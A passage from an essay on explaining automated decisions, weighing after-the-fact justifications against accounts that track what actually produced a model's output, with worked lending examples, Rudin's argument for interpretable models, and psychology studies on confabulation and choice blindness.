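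That second sheet is important because a jobseeker who reads only the list learns what the agency intended, not what happened in her case. Kolářová and Schmude warn that, without evidence from explanations, an institution can tailor its justifications to satisfy readers while its system discriminates. They therefore see explanations and justifications as complementary, whereas Babic and colleagues are willing to do without explanations.

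### A reason for every outcome

An obvious objection is that a resourceful official can find a good reason for almost any decision, as Steve's loan officer did. In a more disturbing example from Babic and Cohen, a racist judge sentences Black defendants harshly and always cites their lack of remorse, which we can assume is a legitimate ground. She never cites it against White defendants. Each sentence looks justified by itself, but the pattern is discriminatory.

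Babic and colleagues accept that people can make up false justifications, but reply that a decider who must give a reason at least gives others something to scrutinise. In the judge's case, an investigator could look up how she sentenced White defendants who showed no remorse. This reply is strong when someone has access to many cases and the authority to compare them. It helps Steve much less, because he has one letter and no access to other people's files.

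Better records would not fully solve the problem. Brandes designed a set of automatic checks for records of decisions and reports that a false record passes all of them. Establishing whether a record is true requires evidence from outside it.

Hadfield's version of the view deals with the objection more directly, because she thinks good reasons must come with an assurance that the decision "did not turn on illegitimate factors". She argues that most people want this assurance but do not care about the mathematics of a lending model. Her examples of invalid reasons for refusing a loan include the applicant's neighbourhood. By that standard, the officer's letter fails even though Steve's debts were a valid ground for refusal.

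The bank would need some causal knowledge to give Steve this assurance, but not a full causal explanation. Rerunning the model with a different address would help, but it would not rule out every proxy for the address. Robbins points out that a complex model may learn combinations of other features that stand in for a forbidden one, and that people may never recognise these combinations.

### Showing that a system is reliable

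Babic and colleagues say that people can trust a system that is reliable and justifiable, but someone has to establish that it is reliable. Researchers tested paracetamol in trials, where they could observe whether people's pain went away. A hospital can likewise check its mortality predictions by waiting to see which patients die. Lending is harder to check because a bank learns whether the people it lent to repaid their loans, but never whether Steve, whom it refused, would have. A model could therefore look accurate in the bank's records while wrongly refusing people from his neighbourhood.

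The bank could test this by lending to a random sample of the applicants its model rejects, at some cost. It could also compare refusal rates between groups of applicants with similar finances. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* recommends a broadly similar focus on outcomes, because the explanations people want from automated systems may be impossible to obtain. Outcomes can show that a system treats some group badly without anyone having to examine how it works internally. They are less informative about rare combinations of circumstances. For example, an applicant with an unusual work history may have few similar cases to compare with.

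### A good policy and a bad decision

A bank may have a justified policy and still treat Steve wrongly. For example, it may refuse people whose repayments take up more than half their income, but the debts in his file may belong to someone else with the same name. Henin and Le Métayer call for decisions to be contestable, which would deal with this as long as the letter gives the figure and Steve can correct it.

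The problem is harder when the facts are right but the model handles them badly. Suppose Tom's records are accurate, but a quirk in the model puts him 57th when the hospital's own principles would put him 20th. The hospital could still give true and relevant reasons for a low place, such as a moderate chance of success and less urgent need than some other patients. To show that 57th was right, it would have to work out his position without the model. It could do that if it had a complete formula, but then it would hardly need the model. If it relies on the model for the weights, it can defend a range of positions but not the exact one.

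For some decisions, a range of sensible weightings is enough. If every sensible weighting would lead a bank to refuse Steve a loan, it doesn't matter whether the model's weights were exactly right. But a small error can change the result in a queue for kidneys or near the cut-off for a loan, and people often have the most reason to ask for an explanation in such cases.

### Disagreement about the standard

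People may also reject the standard itself. A hospital that tries to gain the most years of life will tend to favour younger patients, while one that gives priority to the sickest may choose differently. Babic and colleagues require only a "sufficiently acceptable" ethical justification and leave open how to balance competing moral theories. They say the same decision may have more than one justification. That flexibility is realistic, but it lets an institution choose whichever acceptable standard suits the result it already has.

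Their flu hospital example suggests a partial safeguard, since they expect an institution to admit when it changes its rule and to justify the change. Involving the people affected can also help. Kolářová and Schmude describe a system for distributing donated food in which local people helped decide how much weight to give income, access to food and travel time. Participants became more willing to accept decisions even when the food went elsewhere.

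People can accept a standard that is wrong, as Babic and colleagues' own argument about majorities implies. But open disagreement about a standard is easier to deal with than a hidden cause. If the hospital tells Tom that it gives priority to the sickest patients, he can argue that it should count years of life instead. If it gives him that reason but something else determined the queue, he will be arguing about the wrong thing.

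## The case that an account must track what produced the decision

Critics of after-the-fact reasons think that people like Tom will often end up arguing about the wrong thing, and that this defeats most of their purposes in wanting an account.

### A refusal by postcode

An invented example shows how a false account can look accurate. A bank's model refuses everyone who lives in certain postcodes and accepts everyone else. The bank's explanation tool misses this rule and reports that the model refuses people with low incomes. The income rule matches the model's decision for 900 of 1,000 applicants.

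| | Lives in a refused postcode | Lives elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | The model refuses all 350, as the income rule predicts | The model accepts all 50, but the income rule predicts refusal |
| Adequate income | The model refuses all 50, but the income rule predicts acceptance | The model accepts all 550, as the income rule predicts |

Income and postcode predict the same decision in 900 of the 1,000 cases, so only the other 100 can show which of the two the model uses. An account that names the wrong one would still match the model 90% of the time, which would easily pass a test that required only predictions better than chance. Researchers who measure the match as an average would count the 100 cases as a small error, although they are the only evidence of the real basis for the decisions. An auditor who checked 20 files at random would have about a one in eight chance of seeing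 none of those 100.

Of the people in those 100 cases, the 50 with adequate incomes are more likely to complain, because they can see that their letters are wrong. The 50 with low incomes got their loans and have no reason to write to the bank. Another 350 people receive letters that are right about their incomes but wrong about why the model refused them. One of them might take a second job, apply again and be refused again, because only moving house would have helped.

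Peters describes a similar mismatch in criminal justice. A model predicts whether convicts will reoffend, using records in which age, ethnicity and criminal history are correlated. The model relies on ethnicity, but the explanation cites age. Because of the correlation, people can still use the explanation to predict many of the model's outputs. In other cases it will keep failing until programmers notice and correct the problem. They may be slow to notice, because an explanation that cites age is much less alarming than one that cites ethnicity.

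### Finding mistakes

The hidden basis for a decision may be a technical fault rather than a prejudice. *Ethical Implications of the Use of Language Analysis Technologies* describes a 2018 study of a deep learning model that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays. The model did very well at first but much worse on outside data, because it had been relying on traces of a particular X-ray machine that an intensive care unit used mostly for high-risk patients. A doctor could have written a sound medical justification for many of the model's high-risk ratings, since the patients really were very ill, but those justifications would have hidden the fault even though they were true.

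Günther and Kasirzadeh use a plane crash to make a similar argument. They reply to Zerilli and colleagues, who prefer accounts in terms of beliefs and goals (Dennett's intentional stance) to accounts of a system's internal design. Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, crashed and killed 189 people after a faulty sensor misreported the plane's angle and an automatic stability system pushed the nose down. From the intentional stance, the system believed the plane was climbing and decided to correct this. An engineer could do little with that account, because many different designs could have led to the same "belief". The engineer needs to know that this design relied heavily on a single sensor.

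Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that design can help explain what people do, too. Someone with a neurological disorder that causes involuntary swearing does not intend to insult anyone, and the disorder explains the swearing better than any supposed reason. But scientists cannot yet trace most human decisions to how the brain is built, whereas engineers can often say how they built an algorithm, and they can rebuild it. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that we are more responsible for what algorithms decide than for what other people decide, so we should by default demand more transparency from algorithms. They allow that this default could have exceptions, for example if it kept a powerful but opaque system from making a breakthrough.

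Defenders of everyday reasons can answer that the Boeing case was a malfunction, and that investigators have always examined the design of things that break. The crash does not show that every passenger or loan applicant needs a design-level account. But somebody has to be able to get one, and in lending there may be no event like a crash to prompt an investigation. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* argues more generally that people need to know the rationale behind a decision before they can question and challenge it.

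### When the wrong lies in the basis

Suppose the loan officer had refused Steve because of his ethnicity. Steve's debts are still in the file, and a careful lender would still have turned him down. If good reasons are enough, the bank can use the debts to show that refusal was the right decision. Critics think the bank has wronged Steve anyway, because it refused him for his ethnicity.

Suppose a restaurant manager turns away a couple because they are Black. He never looks at the bookings, which would have shown that every table was taken. The couple could not have had a table anyway, and a full restaurant is a good reason to turn anyone away, but most people would still say that the manager wronged them.

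A defender of good reasons could say that turning the couple away was the right decision but that the manager is to blame for how he made it. If a model made the decision, this seems to leave the couple with no complaint, since a model feels no contempt for anyone. But their complaint does not depend on contempt. If the owner had set up the booking system to reject Black customers without contempt, only because he calculated that other diners would like it, the system would still have denied the couple the consideration that everyone else gets.

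What would have changed the decision also matters. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) gives the example of a manager who rejects an improvement to an organisation's technical systems, citing the budget when he is really worried about his own role. Hatherley and his co-authors think that the budget remains a good justification, but they concede that nobody can rely on it as a guide to action, because the manager would still refuse if the money were available. Similarly, if the bank refused Steve because of his ethnicity, he could pay off every debt and be refused again.

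Babic and colleagues are closer to the critics than their general position suggests, because in the transplant case they accept a rule that race must never count, whatever the consequences. That rule limits what a decision may rest on, so a hospital cannot know that it is following the rule unless it knows something about what its system uses. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) concede less in *All you need is…. justification*. They argue that understanding why a decision is correct does more than transparency for procedural fairness, trust and people's ability to contest decisions.

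The 350 low-income applicants in the postcode example are a difficult case for that claim. The bank can show each of them that a prudent lender would have refused, but it cannot say that it treats people with low incomes alike, because it lent to all 50 low-income applicants who lived elsewhere. Muralidharan and Savulescu could reply that those 50 loans were the mistake. Perhaps they were, but none of the 350 could discover this from a letter that correctly describes their own finances.

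The argument from the basis is strongest for a ground such as ethnicity, which most people think should never count against a borrower. Postcode is less clear, because a bank that lends against a house can acceptably consider whether the street floods, but should not use the street as a stand-in for its residents' ethnicity. (Discrimination law has its own tests for pretext, meaning a stated reason that covers for a forbidden one.) A model that combines hundreds of features may have no single ground that anyone could call right or wrong.

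### One system, many decisions

A prejudiced loan officer misleads only the applicants he handles, and other officers may have different prejudices, but a single model may decide millions of applications. If the proportions in the postcode example held for a million applicants, the bank would send 350,000 letters giving a plausible but false reason and refuse 50,000 people with adequate incomes. These errors would all be in the same direction. Debt advisers would tell clients to earn more, and a regulator who read the letters would believe that the bank lent according to income. An organisation could also mislead people this way on purpose. Aïvodji and colleagues warn in *Fairwashing* (2019) that rationalised explanations can make an unfair system look fair.

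A bank can correct all its future decisions by changing one model, which is much easier than retraining a thousand officers, but it has to know what to change. If it believed an explanation that cited income when the model had used postcode, it would adjust the income threshold and leave the postcode rule in place.

### Rudin's alternative

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, concluded from problems like these that where the stakes are high, organisations should stop trying to explain black boxes and use interpretable models, which people can read directly. Much of the later debate responds to her article.

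Her central argument is that a surrogate model people need alongside a black box must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the black box perfectly, they could use the surrogate instead. A surrogate that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and a person reading one explanation cannot tell whether that explanation is one of the wrong ones.

A surrogate can also give the right outputs for the wrong reasons. In an example from Rudin that Zerilli also considers, the explanation cites race although the model does not use it. This is the reverse of Peters's example, where the explanation hides a racial ground. Rudin would prefer to call such reports "summaries of predictions", because they describe trends in the outputs rather than how the model computes them.

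Her best-known example of an alternative concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, and its owner keeps the calculation secret. An algorithm called CORELS, applied to data from Broward County in Florida, produced a model of similar accuracy with three rules. It predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if that person is:

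- male and aged 18 to 20;
- aged 21 to 23, with two or three previous offences;
- of any age, with more than three previous offences.

Otherwise it predicts no arrest. CORELS searches for the list of rules that makes this sum as small as possible:

share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The number λ sets the penalty for complexity. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only when the rule cuts the error by at least one percentage point.

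A defendant can check three rules by hand. Rudin calculates that if people mistype 1% of the entries on COMPAS forms, more than half of the forms will contain a mistake. Short rules also let people see what a model leaves out. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and she suspects that many judges do not know this. A young man can see that the three rules count his age and sex against him and argue that they should not, though being able to see this does not make the rules fair.

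Rudin discusses two possible laws. The stricter one would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performed equally well. The weaker one would require any organisation that introduced a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable methods on the same task.

### What readable models cost in accuracy

Both laws would matter most if readable models were about as accurate as complex ones. Rudin called it a myth that a model must lose accuracy to be readable. She wrote that complex models often performed no better than much simpler ones on structured data with meaningful features, such as the incomes and debts in a loan file. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Being able to read the models helped more than the choice of algorithm, because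 her team could find and correct problems in the data.

Opaque models now lead the public benchmarks for data in tables. *TabArena* (2025) ranked heavily tuned combinations of models at the top. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) claims a further advance with a model whose classification version has 53 million parameters. Its developers trained it on artificial tables, and it uses an organisation's past cases to predict new ones. The company says its strongest version beats every model from outside the TabPFN family by over 200 points on Elo, a rating scale borrowed from chess. On the usual formula, it would win on about three datasets out of four. The rating does not show how large the gain is on any dataset, and these are the company's claims about its own product. Prior Labs also advertises much faster SHAP calculations, so a bank that used the model could come to rely on the kind of report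 that Rudin objects to.

Researchers have also improved the readable models. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, by Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), focused on models that add up a separate effect for each feature, so that a person can inspect the effects one at a time. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) call that work strong evidence against the presumed trade-off. Their own comparison covered 16 interpretable methods and 216 datasets but no black boxes. They found that no method was consistently best at sorting cases into two classes, as a lender does, and that methods designed to find very compact models took significantly longer to train. *XNNTab* (2025) presents an interpretable neural network that beat standard interpretable models on nearly all its test datasets. The network matched the black boxes on some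 datasets and fell slightly short of the best one on another. Its lead over the standard interpretable models suggests that they had been falling behind.

*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews earlier comparisons of opaque and readable models, which had mixed results. On 16 biopharmaceutical tasks, opaque combinations of models were more accurate than readable models, but only by a limited amount. A study of real policy problems found no direct trade-off between accuracy and readability.

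The size of the gap therefore seems to depend on the task, and a bank can no longer assume that a readable model will match the best available one. Rudin's weaker law suits this situation because it would require the bank to measure the gap on its own applicants.

The gap in accuracy between readable and opaque models could sometimes cost lives. *Stop comparing spells* imagines two models that warn of cardiac arrest in intensive care. One uses five measurements that doctors understand and catches 75% of cases. The other uses hundreds of variables in combinations that nobody can fully interpret and catches 85%. The article first responds that such gaps often reflect too little investment in the readable model. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* reports the opposing view of Watson and colleagues, who think that doctors must use whatever gives the best results on average, even if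 it is opaque. Their view is hard to resist if nobody can improve the readable model in time, but it is less persuasive for lending, where accuracy is harder to check.

### Accounts that nobody can read

An account can also track a process closely and still be useless to the person who receives it. Günther and Kasirzadeh base their second argument on a case like this. They imagine a network that recognises dogs in pictures from 1,200 input values, each representing the colour of a pixel. Somewhere inside it, one decisive feature might be:

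x₁⁷ · (1/x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅

An image classifier may recognise dogs using a quantity that no ordinary word describes, so nobody can say what the network "believes" about dogs when it uses that quantity. Günther and Kasirzadeh call such a system a proper black box. Turning one pixel blue might change the result for one picture but not the next, so an account that cited the pixel would not let people reliably predict the network's outputs, as Dennett's intentional stance requires. An explanation tool might put the quantity roughly into words, but nobody could check whether the words were right. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that for proper black boxes we have no choice but to ask for design-level accounts, which we do not usually ask of people.

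A design-level account would help an engineer but would do very little for Steve. He could learn how many layers the network had and what data the bank trained it on, and still not know why he was refused. The argument may work better as a reason for banks not to use true black boxes than as a guide to what they should tell applicants.

*AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* points out that opacity has several sources. An institution may keep quiet about how its system works, the people affected may lack the expertise to follow an explanation, or the system may be too complex even for experts. Disclosure would be enough for COMPAS, which Rudin thinks people could interpret if its owner published it, but not for the dog network.

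Even supposedly readable models can be hard to follow. *No silver bullet* argues that people who inspect a decision tree or a list of rules cannot be relied on to find an explanation that is both correct and free of unnecessary detail. They may cite many features that made no difference to the result. The article proposes computing the explanation rigorously instead, which it says is very efficient for trees and lists. The resulting explanation still meets the critics' standard, because it is true of the model as well as concise. A faithful account can be short, and in the postcode example one sentence would be enough.

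### Auditing the results

Defenders of good reasons can recommend comparing results between groups, which would expose the postcode rule. An auditor with all 1,000 files could see that the bank had refused everyone from certain postcodes and accepted everyone else. Outside testing also exposed the pneumonia model.

An audit like this does not remove the critics' requirement, because it is a way of finding out what the decisions track. It also needs files that contain the right information. Without postcodes, the auditor would find 100 puzzling decisions with no obvious pattern.

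Results can also suggest the wrong cause. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model that included race to COMPAS scores, and claimed that the scores depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin thinks this did not follow. ProPublica's model was linear, while COMPAS seems not to be, and race may affect the scores only through its correlation with age and criminal history. A gap between racial groups might be unjust either way, but removing race from the calculation would not close the gap if the calculation never used race.

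### What approximate accounts can do

Hatherley and colleagues accept that post-hoc tools do not reproduce a medical system's reasoning, but think doctors can still benefit from them. They cite an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looked for lung lesions with AI assistance. The radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when they also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the output. They became more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. In another study by Wang and Yin, post-hoc explanations helped people predict how changes to a model's inputs would affect its outputs.

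Hatherley and colleagues also report that post-hoc tools have produced reassuring explanations even for untrained models, and that in some tests people did worse with explanations than without them. Rudin objects that a saliency map shows which part of an image a network used but not how it used it. In her example, the map of the evidence that a picture shows a Siberian husky looks much like the map of the evidence that it shows a flute. To reduce these risks, Hatherley and colleagues suggest giving doctors several explanations instead of one, or having them form their own judgement before they see the system's.

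Even Rudin says a post-hoc explanation would have exposed the pneumonia model's reliance on the X-ray equipment. In that case and in the lung study, an expert can compare the account with the image. A radiologist can look at a highlighted patch of lung and decide whether it is a lesion, and she knows something has gone wrong if the map highlights the label on the machine. But a low-income applicant in a refused postcode can only compare the bank's letter with her payslip, and the letter will seem right.

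## Experiments on whether people know why they decided

Steve's loan officer might believe his own letter. Defenders of the equal opacity argument cite psychology experiments to support its premise that people cannot report much of what drives their decisions. Those experiments bear on three different claims: that people decide by feeling, that they find their reasons afterwards, and that the reasons they give are false.

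Any of these could be true without the others. An officer may decide by feeling, because he instantly dislikes an address, yet know this and say so. A judge may settle on a sentence in a moment and only later work out, correctly, what moved her. An officer who decided by careful calculation may misremember his reasoning a month later. *Moral judgment as information processing*, a review of moral psychology, treats the evidence that intuitions or emotions produce moral judgements separately from the evidence that reasoning follows them. The premise requires a third kind of evidence, showing that people's stated reasons are false or leave out much of what mattered.

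### Stockings, detergent and a disliked teacher

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) presents the classic evidence. In one study, the researchers asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned its position. When the interviewer asked whether position could have affected their choice, almost everyone denied it. The right-most item also did best in a study with 378 people and four different nightgowns. Nisbett and Wilson found the effect by accident, after failing to influence people with the smell of the garments.

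The result applies to the group, not to any one shopper. If the 52 shoppers had picked at random, about 13 would have chosen the right-most pair anyway, so nobody can tell which of those who chose it were influenced by its position.

Nisbett and Wilson think that people explain a choice by asking themselves what would plausibly cause it, as an outsider would, rather than by looking inward. In a study that supports this quite directly, they gave 152 students a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions omitted a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving this out made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted much the same effect, so an outsider could have guessed most of what the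 readers reported.

On this theory, people are right about why they decided whenever the real influence is noticeable and plausible. An officer who refuses a bankrupt applicant and cites the bankruptcy is probably right about his reason, though Nisbett and Wilson would say he knows it no better than a colleague would.

Some of the reasons people gave in these studies were incomplete but not clearly false. In one study, 81 students memorised word pairs, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later named a detergent or some other product. On average, the pairs doubled the share of students who gave the expected answer, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. The students almost never mentioned the word pairs when asked to explain their answers. They said Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. Their mothers' use of Tide may well have been part of the cause, with the word pair bringing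 it to mind.

Another study is more like the loan officer's case. Students watched one of two versions of an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. He was warm in one and cold in the other. Those who saw the cold version disliked him and rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent as irritating, although these were essentially the same in both versions. They denied that disliking him had affected those ratings. They said that these traits had made them dislike him, which reversed cause and effect. An officer who dislikes a neighbourhood could similarly find an applicant's debts more alarming, and then sincerely give the debts as the reason for the decision.

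Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong. They add that they were bad at choosing them, since most of the influences they expected to matter had no effect. Their studies show that people can be badly wrong about particular influences, but not how often this happens in ordinary decisions.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have misread the stocking study because they expect introspection to reveal the causes of a mental process, when its proper object is the process itself, and because they confuse introspection with reasoning and remembering. A shopper might know that she compared the pairs and judged the last one softest, without knowing what made it seem softest. This distinction is a fair defence of introspection, but it doesn't help Steve much. If the address made his file look riskier, the officer could truthfully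 report that the file looked risky and still leave out the address's influence, which is what Steve most needs to know.

### Explaining a choice they never made

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in a paper reprinted in *Choice blindness*, found a way to catch people giving false reasons. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of the 354 switches at the time. Including those who said afterwards that they had noticed raised this to at most 26%. Even with unlimited time and faces that looked little alike, people noticed no more than 27% of the switches as they happened.

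Raters who did not know which explanations followed a switch found those explanations just as confident, detailed and emotional as the others. About 13% of the explanations after a switch cited something that only the wrong face had. One man said he liked earrings, but the woman he had originally chosen was not wearing any, so this reason cannot have produced his choice. Another 11% or so fitted only the original face. For example, one participant who had been handed a photograph of a solemn woman said she had been smiling. These people remembered something true about their choice but did not notice that the photograph in their hand contradicted it. Many of the remaining explanations were too general to tie to either face.

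The experiment does not establish the "radical reading" that Johansson and colleagues mention, on which confabulation is normal and anyone who thinks a report is truthful has to argue for it. Someone who explains a choice by looking at the photograph again will give a wrong explanation if an experimenter has swapped it. But if the photograph is the one she chose, the features that attracted her are still in it, and the same method may give the right answer.

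Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, report that the effect has held up in various domains and that people may come to prefer the option they had rejected. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) extended the work to moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, and the others rated statements on current controversies, such as whether the state should monitor email to fight crime and terrorism. A concealed slip of paper then reversed the meaning of two statements but left the ratings unchanged. Someone who had agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor email now appeared to have agreed that they should be permitted to.

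The experimenter asked people to read out some of their answers and explain them. Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one reversed answer. Three raters who had not seen the original answers judged the explanations. Counting only cases where all three agreed, 53% of participants argued for the opposite of their original view at least once.

People missed 31% of the reversals even where they had given the most extreme rating possible, so indifference doesn't fully explain the result. They were more likely to notice a reversal when they had agreed or disagreed strongly with the statement, but those who said they held strong moral opinions in general did no better than others. Some may have gone along with the reversals out of politeness, though the experimenters tried to make corrections easy and later gave people several chances to voice any suspicion.

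An argument for monitoring email may be a good justification of that policy even though it is false as an account of why the person gave the original rating. The survey shows how easily people can produce normative reasons for a position they did not choose. Hall and colleagues point out that it also counts against the claim that people decide by feeling, because the reversed statements should have felt wrong if people had strong gut reactions to these issues.

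### Condemning an act without a reason

Jonathan Haidt's social intuitionist model is the best-known version of the view that feeling comes before reasoning. According to Haidt, a moral judgement appears suddenly in consciousness, along with a feeling of good or bad, and people construct reasons for it afterwards. Brain studies are also relevant, but the evidence most often cited for the model is a set of interviews that Haidt, Björklund and Murphy conducted in 2000.

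*The causal cognition of wrong doing* describes the experiment, in which undergraduates at the University of Virginia heard three stories. One was the Heinz dilemma, which weighs the wrongness of theft against the need to save a loved one's life. Haidt's team expected it to prompt careful reasoning. The others were about cannibalism and incest between siblings. The team also asked the students to drink juice that had been in contact with a sterilised cockroach, and to sign away their souls after death. They expected the students to reject all four immediately and then be unable to say why.

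In the incest story, Julie and Mark, adult siblings, have sex once on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (Royzman, Kim and Leeman, 2015) reports that 20% of the students initially said this was acceptable. An interviewer challenged the others' objections with details from the story, such as the contraception if a student mentioned birth defects. By the end, 32% found the act acceptable. Many of the rest said, in effect, that they knew it was wrong but couldn't explain why, a state that Haidt calls moral dumbfounding.

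A dumbfounded person is not confabulating, because she admits that she has no reason. The interviews therefore do little to show that people's reasons are false. The objections that students dropped are more relevant. A student who gives up the point about birth defects but keeps her verdict may never have relied on that point, or she may have had several reasons and given up only one.

Royzman and colleagues doubt that the students lacked reasons. The interviewer told the students that nobody had been harmed, but people in Royzman's own studies tended not to believe this. In one study, 24 undergraduates rated how believable they found parts of the story. They largely accepted that the siblings would keep their secret, but were much less willing to accept that the sex was harmless. Someone who has been told that harm doesn't count may stop mentioning it out of politeness, while still thinking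 that the relationship will suffer. Others may hold that incest is wrong whatever its consequences, which the interviewer would not have accepted as a reason.

Royzman and colleagues found that they could get people to show all the usual signs of dumbfounding even when those people still had reasons, and that the people later denied having been dumbfounded. Once the researchers accounted for beliefs about harm and moral rules, their estimate of genuine dumbfounding was about zero. An earlier study by Royzman's group also found evidence against the claim that disgust drives people to condemn Julie and Mark. People who were more easily disgusted were not significantly more likely to condemn them, whereas people who perceived more harm were.

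Others think Royzman and colleagues went too far. In *Just wrong?*, McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out that the original study had only 30 participants and never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, but they believe dumbfounding is real. Royzman and colleagues had excluded anyone who endorsed a reason the researchers offered. In earlier work, McHugh's group calculated that this wrongly excluded people about half the time. They developed a stricter test for excluding people, with an error rate below 10%, and still found some dumbfounding.

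In 2023 they tested whether people outside the West would call an act wrong without being able to give a reason. Participants read a story and three counterarguments, then chose one of three answers: nothing was wrong, it was wrong but they could not think of a reason, or it was wrong and they could give a reason. The figures below come from the Chinese and Indian samples. In the trolley story, someone pushes a person off a bridge to save five others.

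| Story and sample | Nothing wrong | Wrong, but no reason | Wrong, with a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incest, 42 people in China | 45% | 17% | 38% |
| Incest, 181 people from India | 40% | 18% | 42% |
| Cannibalism, 123 people in China | 15% | 38% | 46% |
| Trolley, 181 people from India | 23% | 26% | 51% |
| Heinz, 181 people from India | 27% | 11% | 62% |

In a third sample of 253 people, mainly from the Middle East and North Africa, the share who were dumbfounded was lowest for the story about a broken promise to a dying mother (9%) and highest for the trolley story (19%). These rates may be somewhat too high, because people who said they had a reason then had to type it out, and after one or two stories some may have said they had none because it was quicker. Even so, in every row of the table more people said they had a reason than said they had none.

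The Indian participants were dumbfounded more often by the trolley story than by incest. This counts against treating dumbfounding as a sign of disgust, because people usually approach the trolley story by weighing lives against one another. McHugh and colleagues suggest that people learn to classify acts as wrong through repetition, often without discussing why, and that such habits can also grow out of earlier reasoning. A loan officer who has refused hundreds of heavily indebted applicants may now do so instantly and seem to be acting on instinct, even though the debts are his reason.

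### Hungry judges and changed attitudes

People also cite evidence of influences that decision-makers would never give as reasons. In 2011 Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso published a study of more than 1,000 rulings by Israeli parole judges. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65% at the start of a session to almost zero by the end, and returned to about 65% after a food break. Many readers concluded that hunger led judges to refuse parole.

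Weinshall-Margel and Shapard replied that the cases did not come up in random order. The parole board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. Prisoners without a lawyer won about 15% of the time, compared with 35% for those with one. This order would lower the success rate before each break even if hunger made no difference. Danziger and colleagues answered that the pattern remained after they controlled for legal representation. Andreas Glöckner later used simulations to show that the way judges manage their time could also explain part of the drop. Favourable rulings take longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will hear a larger share of cases that end in quick refusals then.

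The effect of hunger, if it exists, is therefore likely to be smaller than the famous figures. The study also compared the rulings with the time of day, not with the judges' reasons. A judge who said she refused parole because the prisoner seemed dangerous might be right about what she considered but not know that prisoners seemed more dangerous to her before lunch.

Cognitive dissonance theory may explain how rationalisation works. It holds that people who do something unpleasant or against their own views, without a good enough reason, feel uncomfortable and change their attitudes to fit what they have done. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Zimbardo and colleagues in which people agreed to a second round of painful electric shocks. Some heard that the research was very important, others that the experimenter was more or less just curious. Those given the weaker reason learned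 better during the shocks and had weaker physical reactions, as though the shocks hurt less, but they did not report significantly less pain.

In another experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe, Bem and McConnell had students write essays against their own opinions. The students' opinions moved towards the essays, but when asked what they had thought a week earlier, they said their views had not changed. Someone who misremembers in this way could honestly present a new belief as the one that had guided her all along.

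A large replication has since cast doubt on the theory behind such results. In 2024 Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues reported on 4,898 people in 39 laboratories who wrote essays of this kind. Dissonance theory predicts that people will change their minds more if they feel they were free to refuse, because they cannot blame anyone else for what they wrote. The replication found no significant difference in attitudes between people given more freedom to refuse and people given less. The attitudes of people who argued against their own views did differ from those of people who wrote about something neutral. Arguing for a position may therefore change people's opinions, but the replication gives little reason to think that discomfort over a free choice causes the change.

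### Comparing people's reports with their choices

Most of these experiments involve something hidden, such as a switched photograph or an influence nobody would think to mention. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, instead asked how well people know the weight they give to features they are shown. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films. Each option was described by nine features, such as a home's size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then reported how much each feature had mattered to them, and the researchers compared these reports with weights estimated separately from the choices.

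A simplified, invented example with three features shows how choices can reveal weights. Suppose a renter chooses by adding up:

score = 0.8 × size + 0.1 × kitchen + 0.4 × quiet

Home A has 6 points for size, 9 for its kitchen and 4 for quiet. Home B has 9, 3 and 5. The renter gives size a weight of 0.8, the kitchen 0.1 and quiet 0.4, so Home B wins by 9.5 to 7.3 and the renter chooses it. If the weights for size and the kitchen were swapped, Home A would win by 9.4 to 5.3. Choosing Home B is therefore some evidence that size matters more to this renter than the kitchen does. One choice is weak evidence, but after 100 choices a computer can find the weights that best predict what the renter chose.

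Now suppose that Ana and Ben make exactly the same choices but describe them differently.

| Feature | Weight estimated from the choices | Ana's report | Ben's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Kitchen | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Quiet | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Correlation with the estimated weights | | 0.95 | −0.89 |

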